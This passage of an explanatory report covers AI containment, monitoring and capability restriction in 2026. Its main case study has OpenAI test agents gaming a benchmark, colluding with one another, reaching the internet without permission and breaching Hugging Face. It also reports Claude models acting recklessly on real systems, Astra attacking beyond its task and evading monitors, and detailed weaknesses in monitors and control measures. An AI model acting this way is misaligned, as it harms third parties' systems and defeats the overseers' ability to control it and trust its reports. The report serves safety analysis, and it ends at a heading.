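| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents, although they are supposed to work separately |
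| 26 May | An agent gets onto the internet without permission |
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI notices agents exchanging messages and using the internet |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team opens an investigation after agents overload an internal service |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service, and agents regain internet access |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
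| 19 July | OpenAI's own monitoring raises an alert |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The alert came 54 days after an agent first reached the internet and eight days after agents entered Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had caught and contained the intrusion by itself, without knowing whose agents they were, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

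The agents were trying to pass the test, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. During the incident, 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most of the agents had already found the expected answer by cheating, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. The program did not check this, so days of further intrusion gained them nothing.

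This was misalignment, since the agents pursued a score in ways OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI did not describe it as scheming, and the agents often described what they were doing in their written reasoning. Some recognised that the attack was unethical and refused to join. One had doubts but carried on after another agent told it to go ahead, as if that agent had the authority to approve the attack.

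### The assumptions that failed

OpenAI had assumed the isolation would hold. It had tested the environment beforehand, but the agents found flaws nobody knew about. A control argument needs a complete list of routes to harm, and OpenAI's testers had missed the one the agents used.

OpenAI had also assumed that a test inside an isolated environment needed little live supervision. Before July, it used automatic monitors to read the written reasoning of models in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It also left out the protections it puts around its public products, partly because a test of what a model can do is more informative without them. Later experiments suggested that the instructions and software around ChatGPT could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test.

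Agents working on separate tasks pooled their discoveries, and one could continue where another had stopped. The containment had also relied on the assumption that these agents would stay separate. *Safety Cases* had warned in 2024 that evidence about one copy of a model does not show what many copies can do together.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that people at the company also missed or did not act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message exchange that colleagues had noticed in late May. They repaired the service and let the tests resume. A control argument has to cover what the company does after a warning, and here the first warning led to no changes for about six weeks.

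Monitoring was therefore mostly absent, so the incident is better evidence about containment alone than about containment combined with monitoring. OpenAI estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring knowing about this incident, and a new kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test.

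### Safeguards overcome and safeguards never in place

Other developers soon disclosed incidents that looked similar but had a different cause. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude had entered real systems. In August it found a fourth, which dated from January 2026, in transcripts the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

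In all four cases, Claude's instructions said that it had no internet access. An outside partner had built the test environments and left the connection open by mistake, so Claude could reach the internet without overcoming any isolation. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had broken into another organisation's system. A press report reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), attributes the break-in to a setup mistake by an independent testing company. In the UK AI Security Institute's case, by contrast, the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, as Anthropic noted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model then took actions that nobody had authorised.

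Missing isolation is easier to fix than isolation that a model has overcome. A tester can check before each run that the connection is closed, and Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. When a model has overcome the isolation, engineers can close only the routes they know about. At OpenAI, agents regained internet access the same day the company finished rebuilding the service.

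Still, a missing safeguard does not excuse what the model did. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. In a simulation of one such situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic was cautious about these rates because the models always said that the environment was simulated, which was true in this test.

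### Two pauses and a shelved model

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research work where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused *reinforcement learning* (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In RL, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold in late August. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never paused any part of its development over safety before. OpenAI was also responding to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, and said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically.

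OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new monitoring of all RL training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and of all tool use by Astra. Automatic detectors check a model's internal activity as it writes, and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automatic reviewers. This adds roughly 20 per cent to the computation that the monitored work requires.

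OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A dangerous run should therefore stop within about an hour of detection. That would have been fast enough in July, if OpenAI is right that its monitors would have given more than a day's warning, but it would be too slow for an agent that could do its damage in ten minutes.

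On 20 September, soon after OpenAI improved its safeguards, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time OpenAI's monitor detected the problem, according to the company's account in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models.

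OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of these models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore began on 20 September, the day of the incident. In July, OpenAI had taken nine days to discover that its agents had entered Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI resumed training without live internet access, in what its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes as an offline world. It also had teams of its own agents attack the new setup, and it closed the further ways out that they found. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from the monitors. A difficult route may still exist, and the July agents had worked on difficult routes for days.

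METR and Redwood Research had also examined OpenAI's monitoring in a pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two organizations reported several new weaknesses in October, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

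Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This finding concerns the model's propensity rather than its capability. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, a very capable attacker, with restrictions, but it was not willing to release a model that tended to exceed its instructions. OpenAI continued the series, and its *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes new protections for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

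### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September, while the September pause was in force, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any RL run on its most advanced models. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls these an "aspirational north star". It doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complicated behaviour appears at each level of capability.

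This moves the safety case earlier, as safety engineers had urged. The July model was never going to be released, so a safety case for its release would not have prevented the incident.

The Indian Express identified alignment training, containment and monitoring as the three main parts of the guidelines. Under the guidelines, developers should improve alignment by removing training tasks that reward cheating and penalising models that try to exploit the test environment. To improve containment, they should attack their own environments with partly trained versions of the model. For monitoring, they should keep records that agents cannot alter, and a serious alert should pause a run automatically.

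OpenAI recommends hiding a model's written reasoning from the automatic graders that assign rewards. This is meant to protect monitoring from the kind of training pressure that worried METR with Claude Opus 4.

The guidelines cover only RL training. They do not apply when OpenAI's staff start using a model, or when the company releases it.

### Which layer matters at each stage

OpenAI described the later stages in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It relies on different safeguards as a model moves from research to release:

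| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments without live internet access | Containment in several layers |
| Use inside OpenAI | More of the internet, Slack, code and internal systems | Alignment, limits built into the systems, and live monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever customers connect it to | Protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale |

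OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it could not rely on isolation alone, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the policy. Containment is still the main safeguard during research, when the model may not have finished its alignment training and has the least need for outside connections. When an employee wants help with a live project, the model needs access to that project, so OpenAI has to loosen containment and rely more on how the model tends to behave and on noticing misbehavior quickly.

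OpenAI's approach is only partly AI control, because in internal use the company relies on the model being fairly well aligned, while still monitoring it in case it isn't. The argument for internal use is closer to the mixed argument in Anthropic's risk reports.

OpenAI also built a central system for stopping work, called Control Room, and announced it on 9 November. Each research task has an identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before the model can answer. The monitor can trigger a stop, which takes effect within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the models it covers cannot run until it recovers. Any task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case.

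These are sensible answers to the failures in July, when no monitor was watching the tests and it was not clear enough who should stop a run. But a 35-second stop helps only after a person or a monitor has decided that something is wrong, and the slowest part in July was noticing and understanding the problem.

### Outside assessors and their access

Almost all the evidence about these safeguards comes from OpenAI. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators the same level of access as employees. On 16 November, the company announced its first four assessors, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

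- **Apollo Research** will study whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run, including any that the company's tests and monitors missed.
- **Transluce** will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

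The assessors' access is much narrower than an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

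That restriction matters because of what went wrong in July. A team inside OpenAI knew about the agents' messages in late May, but the people in charge of the response did not. An outsider who could talk freely to staff might learn of such a gap, but one limited to the records and people OpenAI selects could easily miss it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz also pointed out that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the arrangement made it easy for the company to hide things.

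Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) questions whether the assessments are independent, because OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

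Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Readers should therefore at least learn what Apollo could not check. Mowshowitz welcomed the assessments as a first step, since no one had forced OpenAI to hold them, but insisted that they did not fulfil Altman's promise.

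### Can layered safeguards keep working?

OpenAI argues that it can improve several layers together, so that one catches what another misses. The September incident supports this. The isolation failed again, but the monitor detected the failure, the company promptly stopped its most capable models, and the model got only limited access. The agents in the July incident had weeks to share what they learned. The difference is large, but the evidence for the improvement is a single incident as described by OpenAI.

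Critics argue that monitoring cannot be a lasting solution for a model that keeps looking for ways around its limits. OpenAI rebuilt its internal service in July 2026 and strengthened its research systems in August, but had another escape in September. Its own agents then found further weaknesses before training resumed. When California sued the company in November, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called Hugging Face just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

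Some of these discoveries count in OpenAI's favour, because a company that attacks its own defences should find weaknesses, preferably before a model in training does. The more serious concern is whether monitoring is adequate. When Anthropic replayed its incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning misled it. Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, said that researchers lacked good ways to understand or oversee many agents working together. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident.

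The July agents were also easier to monitor than other agents might be. They wrote down their plans, left messages that investigators could later read, and caused an outage. A scheming model would avoid all three if it could, so monitors that catch agents like these might still miss a scheming model.

OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each new threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can still monitor their models, because OpenAI finds that more capable models are harder to monitor. On this view, layered safeguards can keep working only if developers slow down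 whenever monitoring falls behind.

OpenAI said its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and gave this as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI's proposal would measure progress partly by how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes such scores are hard to compare between companies, and that outsiders cannot verify those OpenAI has published. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

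## Mythos and Astra: keeping the capability and restricting its use

Once OpenAI releases a model, it can no longer rely on isolation, so it has to limit the model's use in other ways. Anthropic and OpenAI both faced this problem in 2026 with models that were very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and both left the capability in the model but restricted its use. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend important software. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely but had it refuse advanced cyber work for most users.

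### Affordances and reachable capabilities

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of capability according to a system's affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities around it. Its *absolute capabilities* are everything it could do if it had whatever affordances it needed. Its *contextual capabilities* are what it can do right now with the affordances it has. Its *reachable capabilities* also include what it could do with further affordances it could obtain from its current position.

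For example, a model that knows how to browse the web has an absolute capability to browse, but without an internet connection it lacks the contextual capability. GPT-4 might not be able to add two six-digit numbers by itself, but six-digit addition is a reachable capability if it can browse the web and find a calculator.

Removing affordances reduces a model's contextual and reachable capabilities but not its absolute ones. An inability argument has to hold in any realistic setting, so it is close to a claim about absolute capabilities. A containment claim has to cover reachable capabilities, because a developer who checks only what the model can do at the start may miss what it could obtain later. Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit before any change that expands a system's affordances, including a release to more users, a new tool or a looser guardrail.

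A developer can restrict who may use a model, what it will do for them, and what it can access. Anthropic and OpenAI began with different restrictions.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic had no plans to make the model generally available, but gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

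Anthropic mainly restricted who could use the model. According to *Project Glasswing*, a summary of the model's system card, automatic classifiers monitored the partners' use for signs of misuse but did not block anything. Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including power and water companies. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

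Some observers suspected the restriction was partly publicity. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the launch to OpenAI's promotion of GPT-2 in 2019, which also combined safety warnings with limited access. But independent evidence supported the warnings this time, since Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack.

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of the flaws have so far been rated critical or high severity. These are Anthropic's figures, drawn from a survey of some of its partners, who classified their findings in different ways. Anthropic thinks the true total is much higher. The figures don't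 show how many of the flaws were repaired.

Anthropic expected other developers, including some who might be less careful, to have similar models before long. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the leading models by 4 to 7 months. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, anyone could download a comparable model starting sometime between August and November 2026. Restricting who may use a model can therefore give defenders some months to repair flaws, and the benefit depends on how many they repair in that time.

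### One model with different safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic began offering Mythos-class capabilities to the public by restricting what the model would do. Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, for vetted organisations, are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the 5.1 versions. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that Fable 5.1's conservative safeguards block most cyber work, while approved security teams can use Mythos 5.1 with fewer blocks.

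The expanded programme, which began in October 2026, absorbed Project Glasswing and has three levels of access. Anthropic tested the levels with Claude Opus 5.5, another of its leading models, on CyScenarioBench, the benchmark of longer attacks that Irregular had used on OpenAI's models. It ran 50 trials at each of the first three levels in this table, which combines results from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026):

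| Level of access | Work it allows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General | Code review, repairing known flaws, checking one's own code | All 50 trials blocked at the first prompt |
| Defense | Also investigating incidents, analysing malware and confirming flaws | 46 trials blocked, 4 succeeded |
| Red Team | Also authorised break-in tests and simulated attacks | No trials blocked, 34 succeeded |
| Specialized | Also testing high-risk systems, such as power grids | 67.6% success with no safeguards |

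The model is equally capable in every row, so the differences come from the safeguards. At the Red Team level it succeeded in 68 per cent of trials, about the same as with no safeguards. Some blocks remain at that level, such as on deploying ransomware, but they didn't affect this benchmark. Safety at this level depends mostly on whether Anthropic has approved the right people and would notice if one of them misused the model.

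Anthropic requires participants to let it keep data for monitoring, though some organisations are temporarily exempt. It reviews applicants for the Specialized level together with the US government. Individual researchers can't apply for Red Team access, even if their work is legitimate. The benchmark provides little evidence of how well the blocks would withstand someone deliberately trying to get round them.

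### Astra's tiered access

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it the most capable model the company has released broadly. OpenAI had already judged the model Critical for cyberattacks, so it relied heavily on restricting what Astra would do. In tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers outside the model add a further check, and Astra is more cautious with accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

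OpenAI warned that these safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including some not directly related to security. It first opened Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to defenders through Daybreak Blue, part of its Daybreak access programme for security professionals. *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (Moon, 2026) reported that OpenAI had already split the programme into two tiers in August.

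In November, OpenAI introduced a specialised model, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* describes as trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. OpenAI says it outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, even those that Astra doesn't refuse. The company first offered it to a limited number of customers in Daybreak Red, the tier for people who test defences by attacking them. Mythos Preview had also started with a small vetted group.

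The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers object to the limits on Daybreak Blue because attackers can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, which puts the researchers at a disadvantage. This disadvantage is real and grows as open-weight models improve. But it is a better reason to approve more defenders quickly than to remove the restrictions, since removing them would also help attackers if Astra is stronger than the open-weight models.

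None of these restrictions removes the capability. Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range once its safeguards were off.

### When nobody asks for the attack

Vetting users and refusing their requests are meant to stop people who want to cause harm. A misaligned model could also attack something on its own initiative, even if every user is honest. OpenAI treats this as a separate route to harm.

In September 2026, AISI published the results of a test in which it gave OpenAI's models a security task in a simulation and switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed an attack outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Nobody had requested these attacks, so a better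 check on the user's identity would not have prevented them.

The rate does not predict how often Astra would do this for customers. A model needs skill as well as inclination to complete an attack, so part of the increase may reflect Astra's greater ability. Astra may also have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this kind of behaviour, but the classifiers were off.

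A classifier that checks a model's actions is a form of monitoring, and it can stop an attack whether the idea came from the user or the model. But Anthropic and OpenAI relax their cyber classifiers for approved security teams, the customers most likely to connect a model to a bank's network or a power company's systems. A limit on what the model can reach stays in place for these customers too, and it doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack.

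The models in the September simulation could not reach real targets, but in AISI's earlier tests with internet access, some models acted against real ones. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had run these earlier tests without isolating the network. He was not at all surprised by the models' behaviour, given that they had internet access and the classifiers were disabled.

OpenAI's results for Astra suggest that a developer should be cautious about skipping limits on a model's reach, even if the model behaves well in tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one of OpenAI's own tests, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. In AISI's testing, Astra did worse than Sol. Both results can be correct, because the tests covered different situations. Six days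 after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever a customer's copy uses tools, which takes significant computing power. If the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before Astra can continue. However, OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade monitoring when testers told it to try. Customers therefore have good reason to limit what the model can reach in their own systems.

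### A coding agent with no passwords and no network

Computer security has a long-standing rule for this, called *least privilege*, under which each person or program gets only the permissions its current task requires. A commentator quoted by IT Brief UK applied it to AI agents, advising companies to block internet access by default and grant it only when a task needs it. OpenAI did something similar after the Hugging Face incident, reviewing research workloads one at a time before restoring their access.

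Suppose the software company wants its newer model to fix a fault in an online shop's checkout page. The company gives the agent a copy of the code repository on a separate machine, where it can edit files and run tests. The agent gets no passwords and no network connection, and it can't publish its changes. The company then lists what a misaligned agent might try:

| Possible harm | What the agent would need | Does it have this? |
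|---|---|---|
| Stealing customer records | A database password and a connection | No |
| Attacking another company | A network connection | No |
| Renting computers to run more copies of itself | Money, a network connection and its own weights | No |
| Hiding a flaw in the shop's code | Permission to edit the code | Yes |

The company can't remove the permission in the last row, because the agent needs it to do the job. A flaw hidden in the new code would be harmless on the agent's machine but could expose customer records once the shop used the code. An engineer therefore still has to review each change before it goes live, but doesn't also have to watch for the agent sending data to a stranger.

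The company can check most of these restrictions by inspection. An engineer can log in to the agent's machine, try to reach the internet and search for stored passwords. This takes much less time than working out the model's goals, and it doesn't require a theory of how the model reasons. But if nobody does these checks, a setup error like the one in Zero Energy can go unnoticed. Inspection also can't find unknown software flaws, such as those the agents used in the Hugging Face incident.

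The company can also adjust the restrictions to the task. If the agent needs a software library, an engineer can download it and copy it across. If the agent needs to test a payment service, the company can open a connection to a practice version of that service for an hour.

### How restrictions fail

Temporary permissions tend to become permanent, because an engineer who is in a hurry grants one and forgets to remove it. The danger grows faster than the number of permissions, since some of them are harmful only in combination. Permission to read customer records may be safe for an agent that can't send anything out, and so may a network connection for an agent that has nothing secret to send. With n permissions, the number of pairs the company has to consider is

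n(n − 1)/2.

An agent with 3 permissions has 3 pairs of permissions, and one with 10 has 45. If the company divided those 10 permissions equally among five agents, each would have one pair, for a total of 5. This works only if the agents can't help one another. In July, OpenAI's agents did help one another.

An agent can also gain access to one tool through another. Suppose the company's test server has a network connection and automatically runs any code the agent submits. The agent can then use that connection indirectly, though nobody meant to give it access. Its reachable capabilities therefore look unsafe even though its contextual capabilities look safe. The company has to trace what each tool can reach, and repeat this whenever someone changes a tool.

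Sharkey and colleagues suggest that an agent should need a person's permission before it goes online, spends money, runs code or starts new copies of itself. They also warn that a sufficiently capable system might use even a single text terminal to persuade its overseers to give it more access. Permissions that are safe for one model can therefore be dangerous for its successor, so the company should review them when it upgrades the model.

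Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without any of the restrictions. Sharkey and colleagues point out that highly capable models are especially attractive to thieves, so the models that most need restrictions are also the most likely to be stolen. OpenAI now encrypts the saved versions of Astra and similar models. The software company can do little about this risk because the developer holds the weights.

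Leaving a capability out of a model avoids these weaknesses, but the developer then can't add it temporarily when a hospital needs help securing its network. If only weak models had existed, nobody could have used AI to exploit the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, but AI wouldn't have helped anyone find and repair it either, and a skilled human attacker could still have exploited it.

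## Removing selected capabilities: filtered training data and Scientist AI

Removing capabilities from a model would sacrifice less usefulness if developers could remove only the dangerous ones and keep the model strong at everything else. Some researchers try to do this by excluding a body of knowledge, such as the biology most relevant to weapons, from a model's training data. Others want to build an AI that understands the world well but has no goals.

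### Filtering what a model reads

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing dangerous biology from a language model's training text keeps the model from learning it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, using unfiltered text for one model and filtered versions for the others.

A program first searched every document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on biological threats and related science. The filters kept documents with fewer than two of these terms, which made up more than 91 per cent of the total. The stricter filter discarded all the rest. The milder one did the same for most of the text, but in the last 50 billion tokens it sent the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. This cut the share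 removed from that last part from 9.4 to 5 per cent. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

The researchers tested the models on harmless facts related to biological weapons, using a multiple-choice benchmark. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder version, where the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in the filtered models' general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

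They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by *fine-tuning*, or training a finished model further on chosen text. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do this, and a few hundred steps usually defeat safeguards that developers add after the main training. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text on biological threats. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore any of the knowledge.

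That is more than ten times the resistance of the earlier safeguards, but it is modest in absolute terms. The fine-tuning text was about 1/1,800 the size of the model's original training text, and each attempt took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. They think good data may be harder to get than computing time, because the benchmark and its documents cost over $200,000 to produce.

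### When the information is in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use the removed information when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract with each question. Both the filtered and unfiltered models answered well. A filtered model with a web search tool may therefore be able to look up much of what its developer removed. The developer's inability argument then depends partly on containment, because it holds only if something keeps the model from reaching that information.

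The researchers point out that someone who can find a document can usually read it without a model's help. That is less reassuring if a capable model can combine hundreds of papers its user wouldn't understand than it is for a single abstract. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of a harmful topic, did stop models from using the abstracts, but no defence in the study withstood supplied text and fine-tuning together.

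This weakness can be useful when a model stays on its developer's servers. The developer could train one filtered model and let only trusted users connect it to a database of the missing material. For example, the developer could restore a capability for a hospital to use for a week, without any new training.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Filters also make mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. At those rates, for every 1,000 hazardous documents, it would miss 20 and discard nearly 1,250 harmless ones. The 20 missed documents could matter because larger models learn more from a few examples.

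Shilov and colleagues train the model on unfiltered data but confine what it learns about an unwanted subject to a small part of the network, which they erase after training. Text labelled as being about that subject can change only this part. Once the part begins to specialise, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled dangerous text.

They used this method to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia. For the same loss of biology knowledge, the model kept more general knowledge than models trained on filtered data, though training was about 6 per cent less efficient. Restoring the biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 85 to 92 million after filtering and only 13 million after a leading method for erasing knowledge from a finished model.

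In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave one network separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The developer can switch each module on or off, so a single training run yields 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. With filtered training data, each version would need its own training run.

Roland and colleagues measured how much ability a model retained in a subject by comparing it with an ordinary model partway through training. A score of 0.60 means that it does as well as the ordinary model did after 60 per cent of its training. When they labelled only half the data, their method scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85. Lower scores are better, but a model that scores 0.60 still has substantial ability in those subjects. They suspect that small models get much of their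 ability in any subject from general patterns of language, which filtering does not remove.

Removal seems to work better in larger models. Roland and colleagues found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on removed subjects widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found the same trend when they filtered out individual tokens of medical text instead of whole documents. In their largest models, this made learning medicine take 7,000 times as much computing power. The leading models are much larger than any of these, though, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether post-training would weaken the separation.

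Other researchers are trying to make the removal last longer or apply to more models. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge during the main training of a model with 1 billion parameters. Restoring it took over 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a finished model, so developers would not have to train a new one. The developers of two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, already filtered out data on certain viruses. But according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), researchers had not tested how well this safeguard resists fine-tuning as such models grow.

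### Why optimizer-building is harder to remove

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents. It has worked less well against tendencies such as toxic language, which don't depend on precise knowledge. Building an optimizer is a capability rather than a tendency, but it requires general programming and mathematics, which a model doesn't learn from a small set of documents and which a coding model needs for nearly everything it does.

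Suppose a developer removes every text about machine learning from the training data of the software company's model. The model could still write a simple optimizer, such as a script that tries many prices and keeps the most profitable. A powerful optimizer would need more specialised techniques, but the model could read about them in a software library's documentation, just as the filtered models read biology abstracts. Removing programming and mathematics as well would solve the problem, but then the model couldn't repair the company's checkout page.

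The Lisp experiment removed a narrow capability. A model without Lisp can write the same program in another language, so losing one language does little to limit what it can build. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no way to cleanly separate wanted from unwanted capabilities when they overlap substantially.

Filtering could still make it harder for a model to produce a strong successor. Training the largest models takes specialised knowledge, and a model trained without that knowledge might make slower progress. But the developer would also lose help with alignment research, which uses much of the same knowledge.

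### Scientist AI

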